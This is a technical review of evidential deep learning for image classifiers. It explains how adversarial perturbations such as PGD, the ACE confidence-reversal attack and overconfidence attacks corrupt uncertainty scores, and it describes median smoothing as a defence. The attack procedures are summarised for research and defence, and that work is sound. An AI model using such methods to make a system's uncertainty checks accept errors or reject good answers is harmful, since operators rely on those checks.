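# Smoothed evidential learning and regularisers for uncertainty estimates under adversarial attack

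## What does an evidential model say about its own uncertainty, and what can an attacker change?

Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains neural-network classifiers to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class, while an evidential classifier outputs a distribution over such sets of probabilities in a single pass. The more concentrated this distribution is, the more support the prediction has. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which derive uncertainty from a distribution over the network's weights and have to approximate it, often by sampling.

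Small deliberate changes to an image, too faint for a person to notice, can change the class that a neural network predicts. These adversarial perturbations can also corrupt the network's uncertainty estimate, which matters to anyone who relies on it, for instance to pass uncertain scans to a human reader. Several defences are meant to keep the estimate stable when the input changes slightly. Smoothing takes the median of the model's output over many noisy copies of the input, regularisers add a penalty to the training loss, and adversarial training includes attacked inputs among the training examples.

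### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the toss of a fair coin, where the correct prediction is a 0.5 probability of heads and more data cannot improve it. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a picture of an unknown object, where more training data would help. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020), which extends the evidential approach from classes to continuous quantities, notes that a network can learn aleatoric uncertainty directly from data, while the usual Bayesian estimates of epistemic uncertainty need sampling.

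A standard classifier ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities have to express both kinds of uncertainty, and they often express neither. Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten "1" from MNIST, a collection of digit images, and fed it to LeNet, a small image network. The softmax version classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees of rotation and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, and it assigned high probability to these wrong answers. The evidential version lowered its class probabilities and raised its uncertainty from about 50 degrees onward.

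### Evidence and the Dirichlet distribution

An evidential classifier keeps the body of an ordinary network and replaces the softmax with a function that cannot output negative numbers. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, list three common choices: ReLU, which sets negative values to zero; softplus, a smooth version of ReLU; and the exponential. The result for class k is its evidence, eₖ. With K classes, the rest is arithmetic:

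- αₖ = eₖ + 1, the Dirichlet parameter of class k
- S = α₁ + … + α_K, the Dirichlet strength
- u = K / S, the uncertainty mass (Pandey and colleagues call it vacuity)
- bₖ = eₖ / S, the belief in class k
- p̂ₖ = αₖ / S, the mean probability of class k

The beliefs and the uncertainty mass u always add up to one. This rule comes from subjective logic, which expresses degrees of belief, including "I do not know", as Dirichlet distributions. Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. If the belief in one class is 0.8 and the others are zero, then u is 0.2, S is 10 / 0.2 = 50, and the evidence for that class is 40.

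The Dirichlet distribution assigns each set of class probabilities p a density proportional to p₁^(α₁−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1). If all parameters equal one, every set of probabilities is equally likely and u is 1. As S grows, the distribution concentrates around its mean. One can read the parameters as counts of examples seen for each class, although the network does not actually count examples.

An example with three classes shows the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Parameters of (1,1,1) and (10,10,10) both give every class a mean probability of one third, so the predicted class is equally uncertain in both cases. But S is 3 in the first case and 30 in the second, so u drops from 1 to 0.1. There is no evidence for any class in the first case, while the second has plenty, evenly divided, which is appropriate for an image that really does lie between the classes. A softmax output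 of one third for each class can't distinguish these cases.

Not every study uses u. Some take the Shannon entropy of the mean probabilities, −Σ p̂ₖ ln p̂ₖ, which depends only on the proportions among the parameters. Others take the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution itself:

h(α) = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(S) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1)(ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S))

Here Γ is the gamma function and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. Differential entropy measures the spread of the distribution. It can be negative, and it is highest when the distribution is flat. Kopetzki and colleagues call it the most widely used score for separating in-distribution (ID) inputs, which resemble the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The choice of measure remains open, and *Stop Guessing* (Li et al., 2026) proposes another, which tracks the gap between evidence for the target class and evidence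 for the rest.

There is good reason to be cautious about treating u as a literal measure of what a model knows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, conclude that EDL methods succeed on practical tasks despite poor uncertainty quantification, and that they are easier to understand as OOD detectors. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) cites a related finding that regularised EDL imposes a fixed uncertainty budget, so its values are meaningful only relative to each other. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, accept the theoretical objections but note that evidential models often rank inputs well in practice. A sound ranking is enough to decide which predictions to reject, so an attacker who can disturb it does real damage, whatever u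 means in absolute terms.

### The training loss and its penalty

Training uses examples with known labels. Let y be the label vector, with a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere. Sensoy and colleagues take the squared distance between y and a set of class probabilities and average it over the Dirichlet distribution that the network outputs. The average has a closed form:

L = Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) / (S + 1)

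The first sum is the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the error term falls when the right class gains evidence and when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some. They tried two other losses, a cross-entropy averaged in the same way and the negative logarithm of the averaged likelihood, and found that both produced excessive belief and less stable results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) reports that empirical results tend to favour the squared error. Sournac and colleagues, however, use the likelihood version.

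On its own this loss tolerates evidence for wrong classes as long as the right class stays ahead. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for an example that the network cannot classify correctly, so they added a penalty:

λₜ · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1,…,1) ), where α̃ = y + (1 − y) ⊙ α

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so α̃ is the parameter vector with the right class's entry reset to one. This leaves only the evidence for wrong classes, and the penalty pulls the resulting distribution towards the flat one. The weight λₜ equals t/10 in training epoch (pass through the data) t and stays at 1 from the tenth epoch on. At full strength from the start, the penalty could push predictions for misclassified examples to complete uncertainty before the network learned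 to classify them.

For an output of (10,1,1), if the label is the first class, the error term is 0.042, the variance term is 0.022 and the penalty is zero, because α̃ is (1,1,1). If the label is the second class, the error term rises to 1.54 and the penalty, at full weight, adds 2.29, so confident mistakes on training examples greatly increase the loss.

The penalty does not constrain evidence for the correct class. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) lists this as a drawback of the method, along with the step αₖ = eₖ + 1, which it calls heuristic. More important for the defences, every term in the loss is computed on unperturbed training inputs, so the loss does not prevent the evidence from changing abruptly within the short distance an attacker needs to move an input.

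Requiring evidence to be non-negative also hinders training. Pandey and colleagues prove that the network learns nothing from any training example that has zero evidence for every class. In their experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an evidential model with ReLU and the squared-error loss reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax model.

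### What the attacker may change

In this literature, the attacker may replace an input x with any x̃ within distance r of x, where r is the attack radius. Two measures of distance are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Radii in the two norms can't be compared directly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by ε gives an L2 length of 28ε. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, Sournac and colleagues allow a radius of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm or 128/255 in the L2 norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 radius of about 0.50.

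Within that radius the attacker looks for the change that does most harm according to some objective ℓ, and the usual guide is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and moves the input back inside the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, Kopetzki and colleagues measured an evidential model's accuracy at 18.1% under FGSM, which takes a single step, and 2.7% under PGD. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and has no parameters to tune, so a defence is less likely to look robust only because the attack was badly configured.

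Gradients can also mislead the person running the test. With ReLU, an input for which every class has zero evidence gives the attacker a gradient of zero, for the same reason that it gives none to the training procedure. A gradient attack that starts there does not move, and a careless tester could take its failure for robustness. Sournac and colleagues warn that weak attack settings and masked gradients both lead to overestimates. (A certified radius, a size of change below which a proof rules out success, avoids the dependence on any particular attack.)

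Attacks differ in their objective. A label attack raises the classification loss, usually the cross-entropy −ln p̂ of the correct class, to change the predicted class, while an uncertainty attack aims to change the model's uncertainty measure. Kopetzki and colleagues, who introduced uncertainty attacks for this family of models, used differential entropy as the objective. They raised it to make in-distribution inputs look out-of-distribution and lowered it to do the reverse.

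The table follows a clean input with parameters (10,1,1) through three outcomes of an attack. Both entropies use natural logarithms.

| State of the input | Parameters | S | u | Predicted class | Entropy of mean | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (10,1,1) | 12 | 0.25 | first, 0.83 | 0.57 | −2.98 |
| Class flipped | (1,10,1) | 12 | 0.25 | second, 0.83 | 0.57 | −2.98 |
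| Evidence removed | (2,1,1) | 4 | 0.75 | first, 0.50 | 1.04 | −0.96 |
| Evidence inflated | (100,10,10) | 120 | 0.025 | first, 0.83 | 0.57 | −4.59 |

Suppose the operator rejects every prediction with u above 0.5. The attack leaves all three scores of the flipped input unchanged, so the operator accepts a wrong answer. The input with its evidence removed is still classified correctly, but the operator rejects it. An attacker who can do this at will can make the system useless without causing any misclassifications. Inflating the evidence is harmless here because the prediction was correct and already accepted, but on an OOD input it would turn a justified rejection into a confident answer. An operator who monitored only the entropy of the mean would not detect the inflation.

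An attack that only aims to change the label can still produce a confident error. It may pass through a state where the model has little evidence for any class, but the loss keeps rising as evidence builds for a wrong class. If the first class is correct, the cross-entropy is 0.18 at Dirichlet parameters (10,1,1), 0.69 at (2,1,1) and 1.10 at (1,1,1), where the model has no evidence. It is 2.48 at (1,10,1). An attack that maximises this loss therefore benefits from increasing the evidence for a wrong class, if the network permits it within the attack radius.

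### How studies measure the damage

Most of the measures use an uncertainty score to sort inputs into two groups: right and wrong predictions, clean and attacked inputs, or ID and OOD inputs. One group counts as "positive". For a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that are flagged. AUC-PR is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. It lies between 0 and 1, though many tables show it multiplied by 100.

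AUC-PR depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. An uninformative score gets an area equal to the share of positives: 0.5 for equal groups, 0.9 if nine inputs in ten are positive. With equal groups, even a perfectly backwards score gets about 0.31, so an area just above 0.3 means the ranking is reversed. An attack can also change the area by changing the group sizes. If correct predictions are the positive group and a label attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, the area for an uninformative score drops from 0.9 to 0.1, though the score is no worse than before. Kopetzki and colleagues' AUC-PR values for telling right predictions from wrong ones stay close to the model's accuracy as the attacks strengthen, which suggests that this effect accounts for part of the fall. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input outranks a randomly chosen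 negative one, so its chance level is 0.5 whatever the group sizes.

Coverage is a simpler measure: the share of inputs that a model still answers when it abstains above a fixed uncertainty threshold. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) reports it separately for ID, OOD and attacked inputs, aiming for high coverage on ID inputs and low coverage on the other two. The figures need to be read together, because a model that abstains on every input also has an adversarial coverage of zero. Low adversarial coverage is a success only if the goal is for the model to abstain under attack rather than answer correctly.

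A risk–coverage curve avoids dependence on a single threshold. It accepts predictions in order from least to most uncertain and plots the share of errors among those accepted (the risk) against the share of predictions accepted (the coverage). If two of ten predictions are wrong and those two are the most uncertain, the risk is zero up to 80% coverage and reaches 20% at full coverage. If they are the most certain, the risk starts at 100%. AURC is the area under this curve. A variant, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones, so that a few early mistakes do not dominate the result. Sournac and colleagues use AUGRC as their main score. Lower is better for both. Both also depend on accuracy. A ranking with no information gives an AUGRC of half the error rate, so a model can improve its score just by making fewer mistakes. Some tables report a single point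 on the curve, such as the largest coverage at which the risk stays below 5%.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from its actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 83% of the predictions made with a probability of 0.83 are right. The usual procedure groups predictions by stated probability, takes the gap between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If an attack turned every (10,1,1) into (1,10,1), the model would still give its top class a probability of 0.83 but would always be wrong, so its calibration error would be 0.83. A model can rank its predictions well by confidence and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Kopetzki and colleagues use the phrase "confidence calibration" for a question about ranking, which they answer with AUC-PR, so little can be inferred about calibration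 error from those results.

### The robustness claim of 2018

From the start, Sensoy and colleagues presented EDL as a protection against attacks. In their abstract, they claim "unprecedented success" in detecting OOD inputs and in "endurance against adversarial perturbations", and they repeat the claim in their conclusions.

The test behind it was narrow, using only LeNet models trained on MNIST and on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then attacked with FGSM at various strengths. It compared EDL with an ordinary softmax network, dropout (which switches off random units to produce varied predictions) and several Bayesian networks. It excluded deep ensembles because they had already been trained on adversarial examples. On MNIST, dropout kept the highest accuracy under attack, but its wrong predictions still had high confidence, whereas EDL gave its wrong predictions high uncertainty. Results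 on the CIFAR-10 classes were similar.

Because the other models have no u, Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean probabilities as a share of its maximum. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that, on small networks, the evidential model's errors tended to have high entropy under a one-step label attack. They did not test iterated attacks or attacks aimed at the uncertainty. A single step may have stopped in the low-evidence region that a longer attack would have crossed, but the experiment cannot show whether this happened.

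The broader version of the claim persisted for years. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) attributed the effect to EDL generating less evidence for adversarial examples. Amini and colleagues also reported that their regression method was robust to adversarial inputs. *Co-Evidential Fusion with Information Volume for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) still credits EDL with resistance to adversarial perturbations. *AEGIS* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on vision sensors, relies on the expectation that adversarial inputs produce less evidence and therefore higher uncertainty.

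Kopetzki and colleagues contradicted the claim in 2020 with PGD attacks, and specialists have largely abandoned it. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou describe EDL as "particularly vulnerable" to adversarial inputs and prone to overconfident errors on them in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), the conference version of their 2025 work.

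## What happens to these estimates when no defence is in place?

Kopetzki and colleagues ran the first large study of attacks on models that output a Dirichlet distribution. They compared the evidential model (EvNet in their tables) with three related models. PriorNet also trains on OOD examples, for which its loss favours a flat distribution. PostNet estimates the density of training data near an input and assigns more evidence where the density is higher. DDNet compresses an ensemble of five networks into one. They list EvNet's loss as the averaged squared error alone, without the penalty on evidence for wrong classes, so their results may not apply exactly to the full 2018 method.

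The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, Segment (18 attributes of image regions) and Sensorless Drive (49 measurements of motor currents). The numbers below are averages over five training runs and come from the first version of the study, dated October 2020. In the abstract of the ICML 2021 version, Kopetzki and colleagues draw the same negative conclusions about all three tests and add a defence, median smoothing.

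The attack radii run from 0.1 to 4.0, with 0 meaning no attack. They must be L2 distances, because input values lie between 0 and 1 and an L-infinity radius of 1 would already let the attacker replace the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels.

### Does certainty still indicate a correct answer?

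On CIFAR-10, the evidential model's Dirichlet strength S separates correct from wrong predictions with an AUC-PR of 97.9 out of 100 without an attack, but this falls to 10.2 under a PGD label attack of radius 0.5. The attack also cuts accuracy from 89.8% to 11.5%. Because correct predictions are the positive class, the AUC-PR of a random ranking would also fall by 78.3 points, about nine tenths of the 87.7-point drop for S.

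The drop of a tenth in the score understates how much value the ranking lost. At 89.8% accuracy, only 10.2 points separate a random ranking from a perfect one, and the clean model gains 8.1 of them, or 79%. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for each radius.

| Attack radius | Accuracy, also the AUC-PR of a random ranking | AUC-PR of S | Share of the possible gain over random |
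|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 97.9 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 71.7 | 85.9 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 48.8 | 57.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 | −1% |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1% |

The raw figures overstate the fall, but the ranking is worthless at radius 0.5. Most of the loss occurs by radius 0.2, where the model still classifies nearly half the images correctly.

On MNIST, by contrast, high accuracy raises the AUC-PR and hides the failure. At radius 0.5 the evidential model has an AUC-PR of 95.7, but its accuracy is 96.8%, so a random ranking would do slightly better. DDNet, with an accuracy of 97.5% and an AUC-PR of 99.8, keeps a useful ranking at that radius. A model can also be more accurate than others without having reliable certainty. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, PriorNet is by far the most accurate of the four models, at 54.0%, but its AUC-PR is only 37.6, so its wrong answers tend to be more certain than its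 right ones.

The tabular models fail at smaller radii. On Sensorless Drive, a radius of 0.1 reduces the evidential model's accuracy from 99.0% to 35.3% and its AUC-PR from 99.9 to 23.2. This is partly because the attacker spreads a perturbation of the same length over 49 input values instead of 3,072, and so can change each one about eight times as much.

### Why an attack on the label also produces confidence

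None of these label attacks had uncertainty in its objective, but the cross-entropy loss, as noted earlier, keeps rising as evidence builds for a wrong class. Its formula for an evidential model with correct class y links this directly to u:

−ln p̂_y = ln S − ln α_y

Since α_y cannot fall below one, the second term reaches zero once the correct class has no evidence left. The loss is then ln S, which equals ln K − ln u, so the only way to increase it further is to reduce the uncertainty mass u. An attacker who is only trying to increase the loss therefore also minimises u, as far as the network and the radius allow.

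Kopetzki and colleagues mixed clean and attacked inputs and tested whether high uncertainty identifies the attacked ones. A random ranking scores 50. The evidential model on CIFAR-10 scores 48.4 at radius 0.1 and declines to 42.5 at radius 4.0, which suggests that the model assigns slightly more evidence to attacked images than to clean ones. PostNet and DDNet end near 31, close to the score for a completely reversed ranking.

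In these CIFAR-10 figures, the values for differential entropy exactly match those for S for all four models at every radius, although the two measures differ on the other datasets. One set may be an accidental copy of the other. The finding does not rest on these doubtful entries alone, because the evidential model's range for mutual information is nearly identical, at 42.2 to 48.7.

On MNIST, detection stays below 50 at every radius when S is the score. When differential entropy is the score, detection rises to 75.9 at radius 1.0 and then falls to 59.8 at radius 4.0. A transfer of evidence from one class to another would produce this pattern. Parameters of (10,1,1) and (5.5,5.5,1) both have an S of 12, but their differential entropies are −2.98 and −2.10. Measured by differential entropy, the input would therefore look unusual halfway through the transfer and normal again once the wrong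 class held all the evidence.

Under FGSM, detection on MNIST keeps rising with the radius and reaches 69.9, perhaps because a single step often stops before the evidence has fully moved from one class to another. This may also explain Sensoy and colleagues' encouraging FGSM result, since the entropy of the mean probabilities also rises when classes share the evidence.

Some models detected label attacks in some settings. PriorNet scored 97.1 on MNIST at radius 0.5, and PostNet scored 99.0 on Sensorless Drive at radius 4.0, though only 36.9 at radius 0.5. Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that none of the four models is a reliable detector. That conclusion has support beyond the table, because an attacker who knew about the detector could include uncertainty in the attack's objective.

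### Can the model still recognise unfamiliar inputs?

For this test, Kopetzki and colleagues used their uncertainty attack on either the ID or the OOD inputs, but not both at once. The OOD data was SVHN (photographed house numbers) for CIFAR-10 and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) for MNIST.

The evidential model's AUC-PR on CIFAR-10 and SVHN falls from 80.3 to 21.7 when ID images are attacked at radius 0.5, and to 34.6 when OOD images are. The attack cannot change how many images are ID or OOD in this test, so the whole fall reflects a worse ranking. The lowest value in the results, 15.4, is what a completely reversed ranking gives if about 28% of the inputs are positive. A random ranking would then score about 28, so 21.7 is worse than random.

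The next table gives AUROC, whose chance level is always 50, for an attack radius of 0.5.

| Model | CIFAR-10/SVHN, clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | MNIST/KMNIST, clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL (EvNet) | 88.0 | 24.6 | 47.9 | 81.2 | 74.6 | 35.4 |
| PostNet | 87.0 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 81.6 |
| PriorNet | 62.4 | 13.8 | 14.8 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
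| DDNet | 87.0 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 97.9 |

On CIFAR-10, all four models fail in both directions. A value of 24.6 means that a random house number looks more unfamiliar to the model than a random attacked CIFAR-10 image only about one time in four. On MNIST, only the evidential model fails at this radius, and it fails when the attacker disguises Japanese characters as digits. The other three stay well above random, even though a perturbation of the same L2 length, spread evenly, changes each MNIST pixel about twice as much as each CIFAR-10 colour value.

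### Reversing the order of confidence without touching accuracy

An operator who monitors accuracy would eventually notice an attack that changes predicted labels. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) present an attack that leaves every predicted class unchanged and is designed to make the model more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. They give the example of a lender that grants loans to the applicants its model rates most confidently as safe. An attacker could ruin the lender without changing any classification, by making the model most confident about the risky applicants it has misclassified as safe.

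The attack, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), works on one image at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the confidence score for the predicted class with respect to the image, and keep only its signs.
2. If the prediction is correct, change every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, change every value by ε in the direction that raises it.
3. Check the predicted class. If it has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no attempt succeeds, leave the image as it was.

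The attacker has to know the true labels, or have another model good enough to guess them, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge as a weakness for large-scale use. But the perturbation can be very small because it doesn't have to push an image across a decision boundary. Even a partly successful attack does damage, since the confidence ranking gets worse as soon as one wrong prediction moves above a correct one.

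Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE against ordinary softmax classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the classifier's predicted labels and takes gradients from a substitute, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks. The next table shows the AURC multiplied by 1,000, where higher is worse. A random ranking has an AURC equal to the error rate, so an AURC above the error rate means the attack has reversed the order.

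| Victim | Random ranking | No attack | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 240 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 223 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 300.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 282 | 89.7 | 236.9 | 317.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 229 | 66.8 | 209.8 | 359.7 |
| VGG16 | 265 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 298.2 |

At ε = 0.005, little more than one brightness level in 255, all five rankings get much worse, but only that of ResNet50, the one victim with the same architecture as the substitute, becomes worse than random. At ε = 0.05, all five are worse than random. An attacker with full access to the network does not need the larger change. When such an attacker used ε = 0.005, almost all of EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident predictions were wrong, while its accuracy stayed at 77.67%.

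Combining several predictions helped only a little. The score of an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks rose from 63.8 to 279.1 at ε = 0.005 when the substitute had the same architecture, and to 182.1 when it consisted of other architectures. A random ranking for this ensemble would score 224. Larger ensembles were somewhat more robust. For dropout, using 30 passes instead of 10 made almost no difference.

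SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide when to abstain, did no better. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a version with a VGG16 body on CIFAR-10, with full access to the model and ε = 0.005. The error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when they attacked the abstention output and to 8.29% when they attacked the softmax score. The model's error rate over all images was 6.46%, so accepting every prediction would have given a lower error rate. The softmax result also shows that an attacker can damage an abstention score without attacking it directly.

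Galil and El-Yaniv did not test evidential models, but ACE would transfer to them easily, because S and u have gradients like any other score. The attack might even be easier on these models. A softmax classifier's confidence depends only on its class probabilities, so ACE has to move a correct prediction towards the decision boundary to make it look doubtful. In an evidential model, the attacker could in principle raise u almost to one by shrinking all the evidence in proportion, without changing the predicted class.

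### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, dropped the requirement to know the true labels. Since no dataset contains the "true" uncertainty of an image, they first had to define a wrong uncertainty estimate. They reasoned that uncertainty should be high where misclassification is likely, and that an attack succeeds if it breaks this statistical link.

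Their threat model has two goals. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty U, so that users trust errors and OOD inputs. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that users discard good predictions or waste time checking them; a doctor might re-examine every tumour outline that the system flags. In the terms of computer security, overconfidence harms the integrity of the system and underconfidence harms its availability. Both fit one formula:

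minimise γ · U(x + δ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

where γ is 1 for overconfidence and −1 for underconfidence. Kopetzki and colleagues had in effect tried both on evidential models. Ledda and colleagues implemented only overconfidence, and applied it to other methods.

Their main targets estimate uncertainty from disagreement among several predictions, obtained with dropout or from an ensemble of five networks. They compared three objectives:

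- The minimum variance attack reduces the variance among the predictions directly.
- The auto-target attack moves the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class. Carlini and Wagner had used this idea in 2017 to get adversarial images past a detector based on dropout variance.
- The stabilising attack moves the average prediction towards whichever class is already in the lead, right or wrong.

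All three attacks used PGD with 150 steps on ResNet classifiers for CIFAR-10, at L-infinity radii from 1/255 to 8/255. The stabilising attack was the most effective against dropout, for both the variance and the entropy of the average prediction, and it left accuracy intact. The auto-target attack is slower because it has to change the class first. Uncertainty rises until the prediction flips and only then falls, much like the differential entropy of the attacked MNIST digits. This matters when testing a detector, because a standard label attack saves the first image that fools the classifier, when uncertainty is close to its peak. If the attack continues and saves the least uncertain image instead, the high uncertainty that seemed to signal an attack disappears.

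To test OOD inputs, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100 and attacked only the CIFAR-100 images. Without an attack, the models correctly rejected the CIFAR-100 images first, but as ε grew, they began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first. At 8/255, the stabilising attack had completely reversed the intended order for both dropout and ensembles.

Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust method, while Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network. These findings seem to conflict, but the studies used different baselines and measures. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout and measured how far the variance fell on ID images. At 8/255, it fell from similar starting levels to the order of 10⁻⁶ for ensembles and 10⁻⁴ for dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv used AURC, which measures how images are ordered by uncertainty, and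 an attack that lowers the uncertainty of every image may leave that order unchanged. Neither study justifies a general ranking of uncertainty methods by robustness.

Ledda and colleagues also attacked DUQ, a method that needs only one forward pass and measures uncertainty by the distance between an image's features and the nearest class centre. They argue that such methods are easier targets because the attacker can compute one exact gradient instead of averaging over random samples. In DUQ, moving an image towards a class centre both changes the prediction and lowers the uncertainty. Even small changes spoiled its detection of CIFAR-100 images, although larger ones did not reduce performance to zero. This is weak evidence of robustness because the attack took ten steps of 0.001, so starting from the clean image it could not have changed any pixel by more than about 2.6/255, whatever the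 nominal radius.

The argument about exact gradients applies equally to an evidential model, which needs only a single pass, so neither the operator nor the attacker has to sample.

In another experiment, on image segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel, the minimum variance attack left high uncertainty along the edges of objects. Ledda and colleagues then pushed the predictions for all pixels towards the most common class, usually the background. This lowered both kinds of uncertainty across the image with a radius of only 2/255. Such an attack can remove an object from the output, along with the uncertainty that would have prompted someone to look for it.

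Almost all of these results concern models that were not trained against attacks. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports that training against label attacks can also protect uncertainty, but Galil and El-Yaniv found that such training offered little protection against ACE.

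## How does smoothed evidential learning work?

Smoothed evidential learning (S-EDL) runs an evidential model on many noisy copies of an input and replaces the model's uncertainty score with the median over the copies. The method depends on inputs with corrupted scores lying in narrow regions. If they do, random noise moves most copies of an attacked image out of those regions, and the median is close to the score of the surrounding inputs.

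### Where the name comes from

Kopetzki and colleagues introduced the method in the 2021 version of their study as median smoothing, for Dirichlet models in general. The name S-EDL comes from later work that uses the method as a baseline. Barker and colleagues, who credit the 2021 study, describe S-EDL in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that it regularises predictions against local perturbations, which sounds like a penalty in the training loss, but they also give it as an example of a post-hoc method, which is applied to a finished model without retraining. Median smoothing is post-hoc and involves no penalty.

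The mix-up may have arisen because the original study also contains defences applied during training. Charpentier, a co-author of the study, lists median smoothing and adversarial training as two proposals in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (2024). The first version of the study, from October 2020, explored only training-time defences. Kopetzki and colleagues trained models on label attacks, uncertainty attacks or random noise, and used smoothing only to certify the results.

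| Defence | When it acts | Changes the network's weights? | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | prediction | no | many passes for each input |
| Training on label attacks | training | yes | computing attacks during training |
| Training on uncertainty attacks | training | yes | computing attacks during training |
| Training on random noise | training | yes | very little |

Barker and colleagues introduce their S-EDL baseline with only its name and a citation, and refer readers to an appendix for training procedures and hyperparameters. Their S-EDL results apply to their particular implementation, so they are evidence about median smoothing only if that implementation takes a median over noisy copies, as the 2021 method does.

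### The procedure

The operator first chooses an uncertainty score m, a noise level σ, an odd number of copies n and a threshold t. For each input x, the system then does the following:

1. Draw n noise patterns, each with an independent Gaussian value of standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and add each pattern to x.
2. Run the model on every noisy copy and compute its score m.
3. Sort the n scores and take the middle one.
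4. Abstain if this median is above t, and otherwise give an answer.

The quantity that the n copies estimate is

m̃(x) = median of m(x + z), with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where N(0, σ²I) is the Gaussian distribution of the noise.

Suppose nine copies of an image give uncertainty masses u of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.34, 0.60 and 0.90. The median is 0.30, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system answers. The decision to abstain is a majority vote among the copies, because the median exceeds the threshold exactly when more than half of them do, and here only two of the nine do.

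The predicted class needs a separate rule, because class labels have no order and therefore no median. The usual rule is randomised smoothing, which returns the class the model predicts most often on the noisy copies.

### Which output to smooth

Charpentier says median smoothing can be applied to any uncertainty measure and gives differential entropy as the main example. There are also provable bounds on how far an attack can move the median. Earlier bounds of this kind covered only softmax probabilities.

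Smoothing u or the Dirichlet strength S with a median selects the same copy, because u = K/S and sorting the copies by u reverses their order by S. Smoothing with a mean can give different results. With ten classes, the nine values above have a mean u of 0.38, but their mean S is 32.8, which corresponds to a u of 0.30. Differential entropy does not depend on S alone, so its median can come from a different copy and lead to a different decision.

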